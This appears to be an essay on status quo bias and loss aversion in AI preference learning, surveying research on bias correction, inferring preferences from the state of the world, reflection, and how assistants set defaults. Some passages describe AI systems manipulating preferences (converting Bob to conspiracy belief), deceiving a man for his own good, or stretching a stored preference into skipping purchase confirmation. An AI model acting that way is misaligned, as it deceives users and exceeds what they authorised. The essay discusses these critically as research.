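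Xing shows that choices alone generally can't reveal whether a preference for the familiar is a bias or evidence of value. If people consistently lean towards familiar formats, the standard method counts familiarity as part of what makes an answer good. Response times can help a little. In an experiment on visual judgements, they gave information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. A system might similarly give less weight to a refusal that took half a second than to one that took a week, though a week's thought doesn't prove that the refusal was wise.

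*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible people would leave exactly the same records but want different things, a program that sees only the records will be wrong about one of them at least half the time. The program can tell them apart using reliable statements from the person, interventions or justified assumptions.

### Modelling the bias and subtracting it

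One approach is to describe a bias in advance and remove its influence. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that infers people's wants, beliefs and biases together. In one example, a woman eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A program that attributes all mistakes to chance infers that she prefers donuts. The paper's program allows for the possibility that she set out for the cafe but gave in to temptation when she passed the donut shop, and it assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the cafe. People who saw similar walks, and knew that the walker had chosen the cafe before, also favoured explanations involving temptation.

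The program could reach this conclusion because its designers had decided that a passing temptation doesn't show what somebody really wants. Many people would agree, including smokers who are trying to quit, but there is no such agreement about attachment to a home.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on simulated loss-averse users, who compared ways for a robot to move through a crowd where collisions were rare but serious. Some users weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains and others 3 times as heavily, and they also gave too much weight to unlikely events. A program that allowed for these tendencies learned to choose actions much closer to the users' own choices than a simpler program did. When the users had neither tendency, the simpler program did better.

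The experiment suggests that a program can separate loss aversion from other preferences if it is given the form loss aversion takes. The experiment doesn't help decide whether loss aversion is a bias, because Tung and colleagues assumed from the start that it was separate from what users value. They also haven't tested the program on real people, whose λ is hard to measure. Suppose a man with no loss aversion refuses a change because he would lose something worth 100 to him and gain something worth 60. A program set to a λ of 2.25 will divide his loss by 2.25, value it at about 44, and recommend the change.

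*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that any list of known biases may be incomplete. A program could try to learn the biases along with the preferences, but then Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies again.

### Reading the state of the world

People's surroundings also contain evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot that has to cross a room containing a vase. Its owner, Alice, forgot to tell it not to break the vase. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is intact, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about it. The paper's program simulates what Alice might have done and looks for the preferences that best explain the room's current state.

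The program does more than avoid change. In another test, a toy train is running and one of two batteries is gone. The program infers that Alice wants the train to run, so it uses the remaining battery when the train needs it. A rival program that penalises every departure from the starting state lets the train stop. In a different room, the rival immediately breaks a moving train to keep it in place.

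Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences their method infers will usually favour keeping things as they are. Like the Burkean argument from long survival, the method works only if people could have changed what they disliked and would have made the effort. In one of their tests, Alice has collected two apples. If the program assumes that she has been there much longer than she has, it concludes that she doesn't much want apples, since she could have picked many more. It would also wrongly conclude that an employee who means to join a pension plan but keeps putting it off doesn't much want to join.

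The method can also miss things that people value but have never had to protect. In a room where Alice had no reason to walk near the vase, the program learned nothing about it, and the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase when the program didn't know where Alice had started, because the program then considered more routes she could have taken. The program would also fail to learn that people want oxygen in the air, since they did nothing to put it there. The residents of an old village may have left no sign of how much they care about it if nobody has ever threatened to demolish it.

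### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes his definition, which includes what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Such an AI would discount a farmer's refusal to sell only if better information or clearer thinking would change his mind.

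The approach is less helpful if the result of reflection depends on where a person starts. After perfect reflection, a woman might conclude that she should keep her old house, but she might have been equally sure about a different house if she had started there. Yudkowsky's definition relies on our wishes converging. *A theory of appropriateness* questions whether humanity has a single hidden goal of this kind, and *Positive Alignment* (2026), which also aims at human flourishing, doesn't assume one coherent endpoint.

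*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a more practical test, which is whether people support what happened to them, judged by the preferences they have at the end. This protects people from changes they later regret. But people often adapt, so a system could pass by moving somebody out of her home against her will and waiting until she had settled into a new one.

Other researchers would stop treating preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good human adviser might tell the owner of the mug that $4 is more than it seems to be worth to her, then accept her refusal to sell without settling whether her attachment is rational or asking her to prove that it is. The people negotiating the standards would still have to decide how hard an adviser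 should press somebody who is losing thousands on an outdated insurance plan.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject human preferences as the target but worry that negotiation could produce standards that reflect bad values. They want AI systems to pursue competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The honesty requirement matters here because a system that judges itself only by results might learn to deceive people for their own good. For example, it could exaggerate the comforts of a new flat to get a lonely man to leave a damp cottage. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this even if he ended up happier.

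### When the system changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers systems that can alter the preferences they serve. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes the idea and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so a system that maximises the total of his ratings will convert him. Such a system could also move reluctant people to new homes because it expects them to adapt.

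The system would protect Bob in this case if it used the preferences he had at the start. But if he was already a believer, it would work to keep him one even if he later had doubts, so the system itself would have a kind of status quo bias about his values.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for such a system and find faults in all of them. They class both extrapolated volition and the correction of biases as attempts to single out one privileged set of preferences. This works if the designers choose the right set, but someone has to choose it. They also propose a cautious rule that lets a system act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have ranks the result at least as high as the result of doing nothing. In some of their examples, the rule permits only inaction.

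A rule that protects whatever would happen without the AI system would stop the system from moving a widow who objects now but would be glad later. It would also stop the system from moving someone out of a wretched flat if they had grown used to it. Cohen's conservatism at least applies only to valuable things.

### Deciding without knowing

A system that can't tell whether an attachment is a mistake may still have to act. Suppose a change would bring somebody gains of 150 and losses of 100. It is worth +50 if losses count the same as gains. If losses count double (λ = 2), it is worth 150 − 200 = −50. Let p be the probability that the extra weight on losses is a genuine value rather than an error. The expected worth of the change is

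(1 − p) × 50 + p × (−50) = 50 − 100p.

The system should make the change only if p is below one half. But it might do better to find out first. If it learns that the extra weight is an error, it makes the change and the person gains 50. If it learns that the weight is genuine, it leaves things alone and the person loses nothing. Finding out first is therefore worth (1 − p) × 50 in total:

| p | Acting now | Best choice without finding out | Finding out first | Benefit of finding out |
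|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +30 | +30 (act) | +40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 (either) | +25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | −40 | 0 (leave alone) | +5 | 5 |

Information is worth most when the system is least sure what to do. The system shouldn't ask if the time or annoyance to the person would outweigh the benefit. Unreliable answers are worth less. At p = 0.5, an answer that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 15, compared with 25 for one that is always right.

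The dispute affects this decision only if λ is above 1.5. With a λ of 1.3, near the low end of the published averages, the losses would count as 130, and the change would be worth making even if the extra weight were genuine.

A harder problem with the calculation is that the system can't get p from choices alone. Somebody has to estimate it from other evidence, such as whether the thing at stake is a family home or a default pension rate.

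The calculation also assumes that the two readings share a scale. We could represent a λ of 2 by doubling the losses, as above, or by halving the gains, which makes the change worth 75 − 100 = −25 instead of −50. The person would make the same choices in both cases, so their behaviour can't show which scale is right. But halving the gains changes the expected worth to 50 − 75p, so the system should now act whenever p is below two thirds.

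### Correcting, respecting, asking and trying

Correcting an apparent bias without asking makes sense when the error is clear and easy to undo, such as paying more for an identical insurance plan. It is riskier when the correction would cause a permanent loss, such as knocking down somebody's house.

Respecting every refusal can also leave people for decades with something they never chose. And a system can misread a preference it is supposed to respect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that remember their users, describes how a stored preference for fast checkout can gradually become permission to skip confirming a purchase. A system could likewise turn "I don't want to move this year" into a standing order to hide all advertisements for flats.

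An AI system could ask people what they want, but they aren't always good at describing it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and write instructions for an AI model that would choose for them. Given their past choices, the model correctly predicted 74 percent of their later ones, compared with 71 percent when it was given their instructions instead. As few as two past choices did as well as the instructions. When participants were asked which source the model should use, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

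In Ellis and Huang's study, a model predicted people's decisions better from their past choices than from instructions they had written. This is good evidence that people struggle to write instructions, especially since instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the past choices. It is much weaker evidence that a system should trust choices over words. The study measured success by how well the model predicted what people did next, so a model that copied people's mistakes would score well. The advantage of past choices was largest for people who more often broke the standard rules of rational choice. Some of these people may have described how they wanted to choose rather than how they did.

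A conversation may work better than a single request. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses guided dialogue, on the view that people often form preferences while reflecting on them. The system must avoid leading people to the expected answer, which was also a worry about the experiment with the Cornell students.

A reversible trial lets people discover what they couldn't predict. A man who is unsure about leaving his farm could let it for six months and rent a flat in town. The trial might show that he had overestimated how much he would miss the farm. But staying in town wouldn't prove that his attachment was a mistake, because the flat may have become his new reference point. In the example above, someone with a λ of 2 values the change at −50 and rejects it. Once they are used to the change, going back would mean gaining 100 and losing 150, which they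 would value at 100 − 300 = −200. They would therefore stay, whether the extra weight on losses is an error or a genuine value. At the end of a trial, a system should at least require a fresh decision instead of letting the new arrangement continue by default.

### Assistants set defaults too

An assistant that asks people what they want must present the options in some way, and its presentation can affect their answers. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, had a chatbot put three of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's decision problems to 756 people. After a simple conversation, people favoured the option described as the status quo in two of the three problems. A more demanding conversation tended to strengthen the effect, but the bias after it was statistically significant in only one problem.

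People increasingly let AI agents choose for them, and defaults can influence the agents too. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out that if a preselected option on a website sways the agent, the user bears the consequences. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) finds that how closely a language model follows a default depends on the wording around it, so developers can't assess this tendency by testing the model alone.

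An agent may also weigh losses differently from the person it acts for. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports loss-aversion coefficients (λ) from 0.88 to 1.585 for a range of models choosing between gambles. A model near the middle of that range, using its own judgement, would accept some changes that a more loss-averse user would refuse. The agent would then ignore the user's reluctance even though nobody had decided it was a mistake.

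A developer could try to avoid influencing people by listing the options in random order, with none preselected and no sign of which one the person has now. This might work well for choosing a pension fund, but for a widow choosing where to live, the list would leave out the fact that one of the houses is hers.
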